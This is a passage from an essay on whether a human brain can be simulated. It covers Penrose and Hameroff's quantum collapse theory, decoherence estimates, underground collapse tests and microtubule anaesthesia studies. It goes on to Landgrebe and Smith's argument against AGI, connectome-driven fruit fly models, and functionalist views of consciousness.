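If Penrose is right about Gödel, the brain must do something that no program can reproduce, even with random numbers. Known physics doesn't seem to include any such process. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possibilities, such as different positions. The Schrödinger equation determines exactly how the superposition changes over time. A measurement of the particle's position gives one of these possibilities at random, with a probability that physicists can calculate from the superposition. A program can solve the equation to any desired accuracy and pick the outcome with a random number generator. Penrose accepts this, so he proposes changing quantum mechanics.

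Simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer can still be infeasible. Describing a superposition of n two-state particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. Forty particles take about a trillion, which a large computer can store, but three hundred take about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer avoids this problem because it is itself a quantum system, so three hundred of its basic units can hold the same superposition. But Deutsch showed that even a quantum computer can't compute a non-computable function.

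"The brain is quantum" can mean at least three things. The brain might use quantum effects, as birds may do when they sense the Earth's magnetic field. It might use them in a way too complicated for classical computers ever to simulate in practice. Or it might do something non-computable. The first claim does not imply the second. The eye responds to single photons, for example, but a program can simulate their arrival with random numbers. The second claim does not imply the third either. A quantum computer might make the simulation practical, but on Penrose's view it could not reproduce a brain any more than a laptop could.

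*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists non-computability, computational complexity and quantum properties as separate objections to consciousness in digital machines. The first two concern what outputs a system can produce from its inputs, and the third concerns its physical make-up. Both sides in the dispute over quantum brains have blurred these distinctions. Tegmark's *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999) credits Penrose with the view that successful brain simulations would need a quantum computer. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, a 2002 reply by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, suggests that quantum computation in the brain might supply Penrose's non-computational element, although ordinary quantum computation cannot supply it.

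### Objective reduction

Penrose's new physics concerns what happens to a superposition when nobody measures it. According to general relativity, mass curves space and time. A heavy object in a superposition of two places would therefore put spacetime itself into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that there is then no clear way to match the points of one shape with those of the other, so the flow of time for the whole superposition is not well defined. He concludes that the superposition must be unstable and will collapse by itself into one of its possibilities after a time of about

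τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is an energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ:

E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) · δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, and δρ(r) is the difference in mass density between the two arrangements at point r. Some physicists define E_G with a different constant in front. Penrose calls the process objective reduction because it doesn't depend on an observer.

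For example, suppose a water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre is in a superposition of two well-separated places. If its mass is spread evenly, E_G is about 1.4 × 10⁻³³ joules and the superposition lasts less than a tenth of a second. For a droplet with a tenth of that radius, it would last about two hours, and for one with ten times the radius, less than a millionth of a second. The formula would explain why nobody sees a chair in two places at once and why electrons can stay in superposition almost indefinitely.

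Penrose reached the formula by a heuristic argument, since there is no accepted theory of quantum gravity to derive it from. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same collapse time by a different route. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, point out that Penrose has given only the collapse time and no equation for how the collapse unfolds. Diósi did supply an equation, in which the outcome is random.

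Everything in the formula is computable. A program can calculate E_G from the positions of the masses, and the formula gives only the time of the collapse, not which possibility will survive. Penrose conjectures that in some circumstances a non-computable rule determines which one survives, but he has not said what the rule is. The rule would also have to help people do mathematics, since a non-computable rule with useless outcomes would help a mathematician no more than coin tosses.

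### Microtubules

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across that give cells their shape and carry material inside them. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can take more than one shape. In the theory of orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, many tubulins enter a joint superposition of shapes and carry out a quantum computation, which ends when they collapse. In this theory, each collapse is a moment of conscious experience and influences when neurons fire.

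Because E_G increases with the number of tubulins, larger superpositions collapse sooner. Hagan and colleagues give half a second for a billion tubulins. Penrose and Hameroff originally favoured 25 milliseconds, which requires about 20 billion tubulins, to match brain waves of 40 cycles per second. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe how the theory changed after a research group reported much faster vibrations in microtubules. Since 2014 it has also allowed collapses every ten-millionth of a second, each involving about 10¹⁵ tubulins, and slower brain waves are supposed to arise from interference between the fast vibrations. The shorter time makes the superposition easier to sustain, though it has to include far more molecules. The theory is also difficult to test because its main timescale can be changed by a factor of 250,000.

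### How long a superposition could last in the brain

A superposition is hard to maintain in a warm, wet cell. When a water molecule bounces off an ion that is in two places at once, the molecule's new direction depends on where the ion is. The molecule carries away a record of the ion's position, so the two possibilities can no longer interfere with each other. This is called decoherence. Orch OR requires the superposition to stay isolated until its own gravity makes it collapse. If the superposition interacts with its surroundings first, Penrose expects an ordinary random outcome.

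Tegmark estimated how quickly decoherence happens in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have a million ions both inside and outside. A collision locates an ion to within about 0.03 nanometres, and the membrane is about 8 nanometres thick, so a single collision is enough to give away the ion's position. If N ions each collide Λ times a second, the superposition lasts for

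τ ≈ 1 / (N · Λ)

With a million ions, each colliding about 10¹⁴ times per second, this is 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Collisions with other ions and with water molecules gave similar results, and the electrical pull of more distant ions gave 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. For a microtubule, he considered a moving electrical disturbance with a charge of about a thousand electrons, in a superposition of two places along the tube, and got 10⁻¹³ seconds. The relevant processes in the brain take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times as long as any of these times.

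Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely and say that Orch OR doesn't need them, but they reject Tegmark's estimate for microtubules because it describes a different model. In Orch OR, the two superposed states of a tubulin protein are separated by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed. Hagan and colleagues also treat tubulin as a dipole, with separated positive and negative charges, instead of as a single net charge, and account for water weakening electrical forces. With these changes, they calculate that a superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They get 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds only by also assuming that a gel of the protein actin and layers of ordered water shield whole bundles of microtubules.

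The complaint about the wrong model is fair, but the corrected figure uses the dipole of a single tubulin, and Orch OR needs at least a billion tubulins in the same superposition. The surroundings can destroy the whole superposition by detecting the state of any part of it. If they act on each tubulin independently, the superposition's lifetime should shrink by a factor of at least the square root of the number of tubulins, which is about 32,000 for a billion. That would cut the lifetime from 10⁻⁴ seconds to about three billionths of a second, unless the shielding is very good.

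Their other main objection is that Tegmark's formula for microtubules gives shorter decoherence times at lower temperatures, whereas cold normally protects superpositions. This objection is weaker than it seems. Tegmark deliberately assumed that the position of each surrounding ion is as definite as quantum mechanics allows, which makes decoherence as slow as possible. The odd temperature dependence comes from that assumption, so it is a feature of an upper limit on the decoherence time, not a prediction of what cooling a brain would do.

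Later work has not settled which estimate is right. In *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), Rosa and Faber concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they disagreed with parts of both papers and thought some other quantum model of the brain might survive. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites an estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) argues for much longer times, but assumes that ordered water inside the tubes protects the quantum states. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) drops the assumption that the surroundings retain no memory of each interaction. The result for neurons stays the same. For microtubules, the old figure would no longer be an upper limit if their surroundings have a long enough memory, though this doesn't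 show that microtubules sustain useful superpositions.

Experiments on microtubules outside the body have found that energy from absorbed light travels surprisingly far, about 6.6 nanometres, between molecules of tryptophan, one of tubulin's building blocks. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduce this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres, respectively. Ma and Wang regard quantum effects as the more natural explanation of the long distance. But it is still shorter than a single tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres long, and Orch OR needs a superposition that spans thousands of neurons. In calculations for larger structures, *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) finds that the irregularities of real tubulin break long-range coherence into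 small patches.

All of this concerns whether the brain uses quantum effects. Even if the superpositions had lasted a full second, the brain would still have been computable, although simulating it might have required more computing power than classical computers have.

### Underground tests of collapse

Other experiments test whether gravity makes superpositions collapse at all. In Diósi's version, the random process behind the collapse constantly jostles every particle, which makes charged particles give off faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where the rock overhead blocks almost all cosmic rays. They ran a germanium detector for about 62 days and recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, where they expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity.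 They did not consider the difference good evidence of collapse.

The amount of radiation depends on R₀, the length over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. If particles were perfect points, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse at once. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation, with the radiation proportional to 1/R₀³. Penrose's approach sets R₀ to the distance over which a nucleus is naturally spread out in the material, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the germanium crystal. With that value, the detector should have recorded roughly 140,000 events from collapse alone. The experiment therefore ruled out Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's choice of R₀. If the equation is right, R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. The dark-matter detector XENONnT has since raised this limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

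Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and several members of the Gran Sasso team, reject the claim that these results refute Penrose. Penrose's lifetime formula does not predict any radiation without an equation for the collapse, so the experiments have not tested it. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) proposes a deterministic collapse that produces no such radiation. A direct test would put a small mirror into a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts, but experimenters can't yet isolate a mirror well enough. Confirming the formula would show that gravity causes collapse, but not whether the outcomes are random, deterministic or non-computable.

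### Anaesthesia and microtubules

Hameroff proposes that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by binding to tubulin and disturbing its quantum states. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay unconsciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this with eight male rats. They repeatedly exposed each rat to isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn over when laid on its back. After several sessions, they injected the microtubule stabiliser epothilone B and continued the tests. The researchers who took the times didn't know which injections contained the drug.

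After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (p = 0.0016), and the time increased in seven of the eight. The main weakness is that all the sessions with the drug came after all the sessions without it, and rats can build up tolerance to isoflurane. In four rats that had not received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds between early and late sessions, though over about ten weeks instead of three. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for about 40 of the 69 seconds in the main experiment, but the margin of error is wide enough to cover the whole effect. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the increase fell from 37–109 seconds to 13–43 seconds, so 40 seconds of tolerance could explain most or all of what remained. A control group given dummy injections on the same schedule would have made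 it much easier to separate the drug's effect from tolerance.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 review by Michael Wiest, who took part in the rat experiment, and Arjan Singh Puniani, cites a study in mice that also found an interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. In another experiment, an anaesthetic related to anthracene immobilised tadpoles by acting on their microtubules. Surgical patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy seemed slightly resistant to anaesthesia, but the evidence from patients is mixed. Khan and colleagues note that these patients needed more opioid painkillers and their blood pressure rose more when surgeons made the first cut, but they showed no significant difference in heart rate or in the amount of anaesthetic they received.

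Together these studies make it fairly plausible that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but that part need not involve quantum effects. Microtubules transport material inside neurons and affect how they fire, so a drug that stiffens them could change an animal's response to an anaesthetic through ordinary chemistry. As a more specific test, Ma and Wang suggest measuring quantum signals in microtubules under many anaesthetics at different doses, to see whether the drugs that suppress the signals most also cause unconsciousness most easily. They also call for larger studies, registered in advance, by independent laboratories.

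A positive result would support the claim that the brain uses quantum effects. But experiments on microtubules seem unable to support the claim of non-computability, because any finite record of collapses could come from a computable rule or from pure chance.

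## Whether an adequate model of a brain can be obtained

A brain could be computable and still be impossible to simulate. A simulation needs equations, values for their parameters, and a starting state, and perhaps nobody can obtain them. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make this objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They accept that the brain is physical, and they don't claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They add that the physical Church–Turing thesis is only a conjecture, but their main objection doesn't depend on the thesis being false. The essay defends their book, first published in 2022, in which they argued that AGI is mathematically impossible.

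### The modelling argument

Landgrebe and Smith hold that every algorithm a computer runs implements a mathematical model, so no amount of computing power will reproduce what a system does without an adequate model of it. They think adequate models are available only for systems that explicit equations can describe. They class the brain as a complex system. The parts of such systems depend on one another and on context, and the systems constantly exchange energy with their surroundings and have no stable set of possible states. Scientists have only partial models of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith count large language models among these partial models, describing them as models of mostly correct syntax.

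Landgrebe and Smith point out that modelling a brain from its physics would require the starting quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the environment that affects them. Nobody has any prospect of measuring that. But a simulation would need this information only if it had to follow the brain's exact trajectory, which AGI doesn't require.

Another way is to learn the model from data, as engineers do when they train a neural network. Theorems from 1989 show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, if it has enough artificial neurons and its inputs stay within a bounded range. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but think it helps little, because the theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training on limited examples will find them. The theorems also assume a fixed function, and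 Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour is a stable function of anything.

### Ergodicity and learning from the past

Their formal argument depends on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over many parallel runs:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

The left side is the average of a quantity X over a single run of length T, and E[X] is the average over all possible runs. Throwing a die is ergodic because one die thrown 6,000 times gives about the same average as 6,000 dice thrown once. Pólya's urn is non-ergodic, since one urn may settle at 80% red balls and another at 10%, while the average over all urns is 50%.

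Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% per round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have about £13,000 on average, because a few extremely lucky players raise the average. A player who won exactly half the rounds has 52 pence, and only about 14% of players have more than they started with.

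In machine learning, engineers judge a network by its average error on examples. That average reliably predicts later errors only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so later cases will always come from a different distribution, and good test results cannot guarantee good performance on them.

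However, a program can easily simulate the gamble by picking one of the two factors at random in each round, which produces every possible history with the right probability. The gamble is also easy to learn, since anyone who watched one player for a few hundred rounds would notice that wealth always changes by one of two factors, each about half the time. Watching one player is enough because the sequence of factors is ergodic, even though the player's wealth is not, and the program needs only the factors.

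Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. But then the obstacle is the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity does not imply. They also give the everyday example of a bottle of water, whose molecules they say behave ergodically if the bottle is left alone and non-ergodically if someone heats or shakes it. Engineers routinely simulate heated and stirred water without predicting where each molecule will go, so non-ergodicity in this sense does not prevent simulation.

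They also conflate non-ergodicity with a difference between the training data and later data. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its factors always have the same distribution. Conversely, a town's weather might be ergodic over centuries, but a network trained only on its summers would predict its winters badly.

The argument is more convincing against models that learn only from records of behaviour. Years of data on whether a woman orders coffee or tea may be little help in predicting what she would do in a foreign café where she can't read the menu. Her ion channels obey the same physics abroad, so a simulation of her neurons could calculate how they respond to the new input without having to extrapolate from her past orders.

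Non-ergodicity makes a brain simulation harder to build, because neuroscientists often combine measurements from many animals. Suppose half of all rats store a memory by strengthening connection A, and the other half by strengthening connection B. Averaging their measurements would give two connections of medium strength, which might match no real rat and might not store the memory.

### Perfect and partial models

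William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematical method can model complex systems from the claim that no such method is possible. AGI would be impossible only if the second claim were true, but he finds that the book's arguments support only the first. A proof of the second claim would have to resemble the proof that no program solves the halting problem, and the book doesn't contain one. To rule out new mathematics, Landgrebe and Smith appealed to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

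The 2026 essay does not prove that the models are unobtainable either. Landgrebe and Smith still claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but they now describe the problem as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. The lack of a proof, however, doesn't mean that anyone can obtain them.

Rapaport also objects that an adequate model need not be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that the cars only have to be as safe as human drivers, who are far from perfect. People also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. Human intelligence covers a range, and AGI only has to fall within it. He adds that a model which left nothing out might be worse, because irrelevant detail would overwhelm it.

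In the book, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even approximate models must fail, because the models' results deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport reads this as a claim about computing time and replies that problems that are hard in general often have easy cases. A better reply is that exponential deviation, which occurs in any chaotic system, only prevents a model from following the brain's exact trajectory.

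Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, so it would not be a predictive model of an open environment, in which new situations keep arising. It would not be such a model, but a brain doesn't contain a complete model of its environment either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. If a brain can do this, so can a simulation that responds to each input with the same probabilities, provided it receives input from the real environment through cameras and microphones. It would not be limited to one trajectory, because different input would produce different behaviour.

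This reply assumes that the simulation stays accurate in untested situations. Its accuracy there depends on what the modellers left out.

### How much detail a model can leave out

Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. A hot-air balloonist doesn't need to apply the laws of mechanics to every atom in the balloon. A few quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of the air, are enough. Such a description has statistical closure, meaning that it predicts the probabilities of its own future states without the details it leaves out. If X is the full state of a system and Y is the simplified description, the condition is

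P(next Y | Y, X) = P(next Y | Y)

Knowing X in addition to Y would not change the odds of what Y does next, so a program can replace the missing detail with random numbers that have the right probabilities.

The condition can fail even if the probabilities are right on average. For example, the synapse described earlier releases for 2% of spikes when the animal is drowsy and 18% when it is alert. If each state lasts for hours and the synapse has just failed ten times in a row, the animal is probably drowsy. The real chance of release at the next spike is then about 4%, not the average of 10%.

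A model that doesn't track drowsiness could make the probability of release depend on recent releases. Either way, the model needs some memory. Detail that changes quickly and leaves no trace, such as the jostling of water molecules, is therefore the safest to replace with noise. Replacing a slowly changing hormone level with noise is riskier.

Nobody has shown that any description of the brain simpler than its full physics has statistical closure. Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, which amounts to assuming that some simpler description has it, at least approximately.

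Heninger (2023) uses bird navigation to argue that an adequate model of a brain may need very fine detail. Many birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field, apparently through a quantum process in their eyes. When light hits a pigment called cryptochrome, an electron jumps from one molecule to another, leaving behind a partner electron whose spin, a quantum property, points the opposite way. The magnetic field affects how often one of the spins flips, and a flip changes which chemical the pair produces. Neurons in the retina respond to the relative amounts of the two chemicals. Predicting where the bird will fly therefore requires at least some quantum calculation.

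Heninger acknowledges that the calculation only has to be done once. Only the concentrations of the two products at each strength and direction of the field affect the rest of the bird. A commenter on the post suggested inserting a compass into the model. A table of concentrations would do the same job, so this is a good example of statistical closure.

Heninger's stronger point is that biologists would probably not have noticed if some other part of the bird relied on quantum mechanics in a more complicated way. They have good evidence for the compass mechanism partly because it is simple. A modeller who didn't know that birds sense magnetic fields would leave out the compass, and the simulated bird would get lost.

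Two philosophers have argued that the brain's fine detail is too closely tied to its functions for a simplified copy to share them. In 2016 Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that a computer simulating metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps cells alive, would be organised very differently from the cells. In 2022 Rosa Cao examined the idea of replacing neurons one by one with artificial parts. Neurons do much more than exchange spikes. For example, they interact with blood vessels and glia, and respond to chemicals that drift through the tissue. An artificial part that did all of this might have to be very much like a neuron.

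ATP shows how entangled these functions are. Cells use it as their main supply of energy, but neurons and glia also release it as a signal. As cells use up ATP, some of it breaks down into adenosine, which makes people sleepy. Caffeine works by blocking adenosine receptors. A model that left out this chemistry could hardly predict how a bad night's sleep would affect a woman's choice between coffee and tea, or how alert she would be after drinking it.

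A simulation can, however, include ATP as a number without using it for energy. Cao's problem is also most severe for a single artificial neuron in a living brain, because the neuron has to work with the tissue around it. In a simulation of the whole brain, the neurons only have to interact with each other and with the simulated chemistry. But every added chemical brings more parameters that somebody has to measure. Godfrey-Smith could reply that such a program is still organised differently from a living brain, but this matters more for consciousness than for ability.

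Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence requires the whole system to function, because psychoactive drugs disturb only part of it and still impair people. The effects of these drugs show that a model needs some of the brain's chemistry, but not that it needs all of it. People remain intelligent through large changes in hormones, blood sugar and caffeine.

Modellers may not need the brain's exact starting state either. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and these patients normally wake with their memories. The memories must therefore be stored in something more lasting than the pattern of spikes at one moment, such as the strengths of synapses.

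### Turing's Wager

Behaviour alone is unlikely to reveal which details matter. In his 1950 paper, Turing thought that someone could not learn to predict a digital computer by observing it for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". His evidence was his program on the Manchester computer, which replied to sixteen-digit numbers within two seconds. At one question every two seconds, a thousand years of questions would cover only about one in 630,000 of the possible numbers.

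In 2017 Andrew Thwaites and colleagues applied this to neuroscience under the name "Turing's Wager". They read Turing as arguing that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years to find. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot have objected that Turing never made this argument, and they seem to be right. Turing was replying to people who thought that no complete set of laws governs human behaviour. He argued that such laws might exist even if a long search had failed to find them, just as the rules of his program existed whether or not anyone could discover them. This also counts against inferring from the failure of past models that no model is possible.

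Brains should be easier to figure out than Turing's program. People usually behave similarly in similar situations, whereas a good scrambling program gives unrelated answers to neighbouring numbers. Scientists can also look inside a brain, and anyone who could read Turing's program from the computer's memory could easily have predicted its answers.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give a modern example of the limits of modelling a brain from behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. They would call this model a simulation of the writer, and they reserve "emulation" for a model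 that produces the same behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

### Simulated flies

The best evidence on how far a brain's structure determines its activity comes from fruit flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of an adult fly. They used a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them, which other researchers had traced from electron microscope images. For each neuron, the program calculates a voltage v and an input g:

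dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to −52. When it fires, g in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act together to make a resting neuron fire. All neurons have the same parameters, and the team adjusted only the 0.275.

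When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity in every run reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the activity reached that neuron in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, to see which would make the flies extend the proboscis. The model had predicted that eleven types would do so, and ten of them did. Four of the other 95 types did too. The predictions were thus right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87%, but would have missed all fourteen types that made the flies extend the proboscis.

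The team could test 164 predictions, of which 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment. The most impressive prediction concerned taste neurons that researchers had thought made flies like weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, but not when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both results.

Some of the model's failures show which details matter. Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron often has no activity to suppress. This probably explains why the model missed an inhibitory cell type that triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by suppressing another inhibitory cell. The model also missed a cell type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Disrupting neuropeptide production in these cells had much the same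 effect on flies' behaviour as silencing the cells.

The equations contain no noise, so runs differ only because the program stimulates the sensory neurons at random times. Most of the tests concerned whether a neuron responds or whether a fly extends its proboscis, which is a small part of the same-competence standard. Shiu and colleagues did not test whether the model's responses vary from trial to trial as a fly's do, and they warn that its exact firing rates are probably wrong. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the model would meet the same-distribution standard.

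Another group trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect motion, using the connectome to limit which neurons could influence each other. According to Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*, the model predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces the results of more than two dozen earlier studies. Machine Learning for Science (2024) reports that the model leaves out neuromodulation (chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond), glia and electrical synapses. Cao's argument gives reason to worry about leaving out such details, yet many of the model's predictions were correct without them.

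In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected the brain model by Shiu, who works there, to a simulated fly body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The company called this the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon had not released the code connecting the brain to the body, which was the only new part. Without that code, outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

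A trained connection between a brain model and a body can produce realistic movement from almost any brain model. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by connecting a fly's body to a simulation of the 302 neurons of a millimetre-long worm, which has no legs. Signals from the fly's body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. A separate neural network, trained to imitate recordings of real flies, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The resulting walk was very much like a real fly's.

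Brunton and colleagues call their model scientifically meaningless because all the learning took place in the added network. They think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well in place of the worm's brain. The model by Shiu and colleagues is much better evidence about real brains because it failed when they shuffled its connections. A system that learned its abilities instead of copying them from a brain could still be an AGI, but its success would be evidence for machine learning and not for brain simulation.

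The same problem affects a series of demonstrations from September 2026. That month, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Unlike the connectome that Shiu and colleagues used, it includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games such as Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. Leong thinks these demonstrations show that the map is useful.

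Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, is more sceptical. Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one piece of music, didn't work on others and made little use of what the fly saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself, which Mineault thinks makes the fly's wiring irrelevant. The connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell.

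### What is missing for mammals

Zanichelli and colleagues describe large gaps in recordings of neural activity, even for small animals. Nobody has recorded every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a young zebrafish and half the neurons of a worm, but usually sample too slowly to detect single spikes. In mice, researchers can record from about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

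Maps of brain structure are also far from complete. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In a human sample of similar size, researchers have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain over $8 trillion. The images of one human brain would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

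Computing power is less of a problem, at least for mice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics processor could do the calculations for a simple model of a mouse brain in real time, although its memory is several times too small. Finding the right parameters is much harder, because most connectomes don't show which receptors and ion channels each cell has, and researchers rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain.

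Recording more activity will not always determine the parameters, because different models can produce the same recordings. For example, if two neurons tend to fire together, one may be exciting the other, or a third neuron may be exciting both. Researchers can distinguish these cases by activating one of the neurons and seeing whether the other responds. To do this for a whole brain, they would have to activate huge numbers of neurons in turn.

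Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult. Mapping the brain's structure is easier because preserved tissue can be imaged slowly. They therefore recommend collecting complete data on wiring, molecules and activity in worms, flies and young zebrafish to learn how structure determines function. Researchers could then apply what they learn to structural maps of mammalian brains. This would also directly test Landgrebe and Smith's claim, which would be hard to reconcile with a model that correctly predicted how a new animal responds to new situations.

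Success with small animals might not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and drives much of their neural activity, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model of a human brain would therefore need the strengths of individual synapses and the rules by which they change. Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the model would also need to include glia, hormones or the states of single molecules.

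## Whether randomness or inexact copying matters for consciousness

A brain model that left out glia and hormones might still do everything a person can do, but it might not be conscious. Here, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Objections to conscious simulations are often based on some difference between the copy and the original, and they tend to confuse three questions: whether the simulation would have any experience at all, whether it would have the same experience as the original, and whether it would be the same person.

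Whether a simulation is conscious, whether it has the same experiences as the original, and whether it is the same person can have different answers. If a woman in a café happens to order tea instead of coffee, she has a different experience, but she is just as conscious and still the same person. Identical twins who share a pot of tea may have very similar experiences, yet they are two people.

Chance variation therefore can't by itself make a system unconscious. If the woman's own brain ran again from the same state, it would follow a different trajectory. Anyone who says a simulation lacks consciousness because its trajectory differs would have to say the same about her brain on its second run. A critic would have to point to some other difference between the simulation and her brain, and which differences matter depends on the theory of consciousness.

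### One run or a table of probabilities

If computational functionalism required one exact sequence of states, a noisy brain could hardly ever perform the right computation twice. But functionalists have allowed for chance since the 1960s. Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, describes how Hilary Putnam, the view's chief founder, came to identify mental states with the states of a probabilistic Turing machine. Such a machine follows a table that gives the probability of each possible next state:

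P(next state | present state, input)

In a simplified table for the woman in the café, the row for "undecided, and the waiter asks" would give coffee a probability of 0.7 and tea 0.3, whichever drink she then orders. The program is the whole table, and a morning is one path through it. A simulation with the same table runs the same program even when it takes a different path. On this reading, the table determines whether the system is conscious, while its experience at a particular moment also depends on the path.

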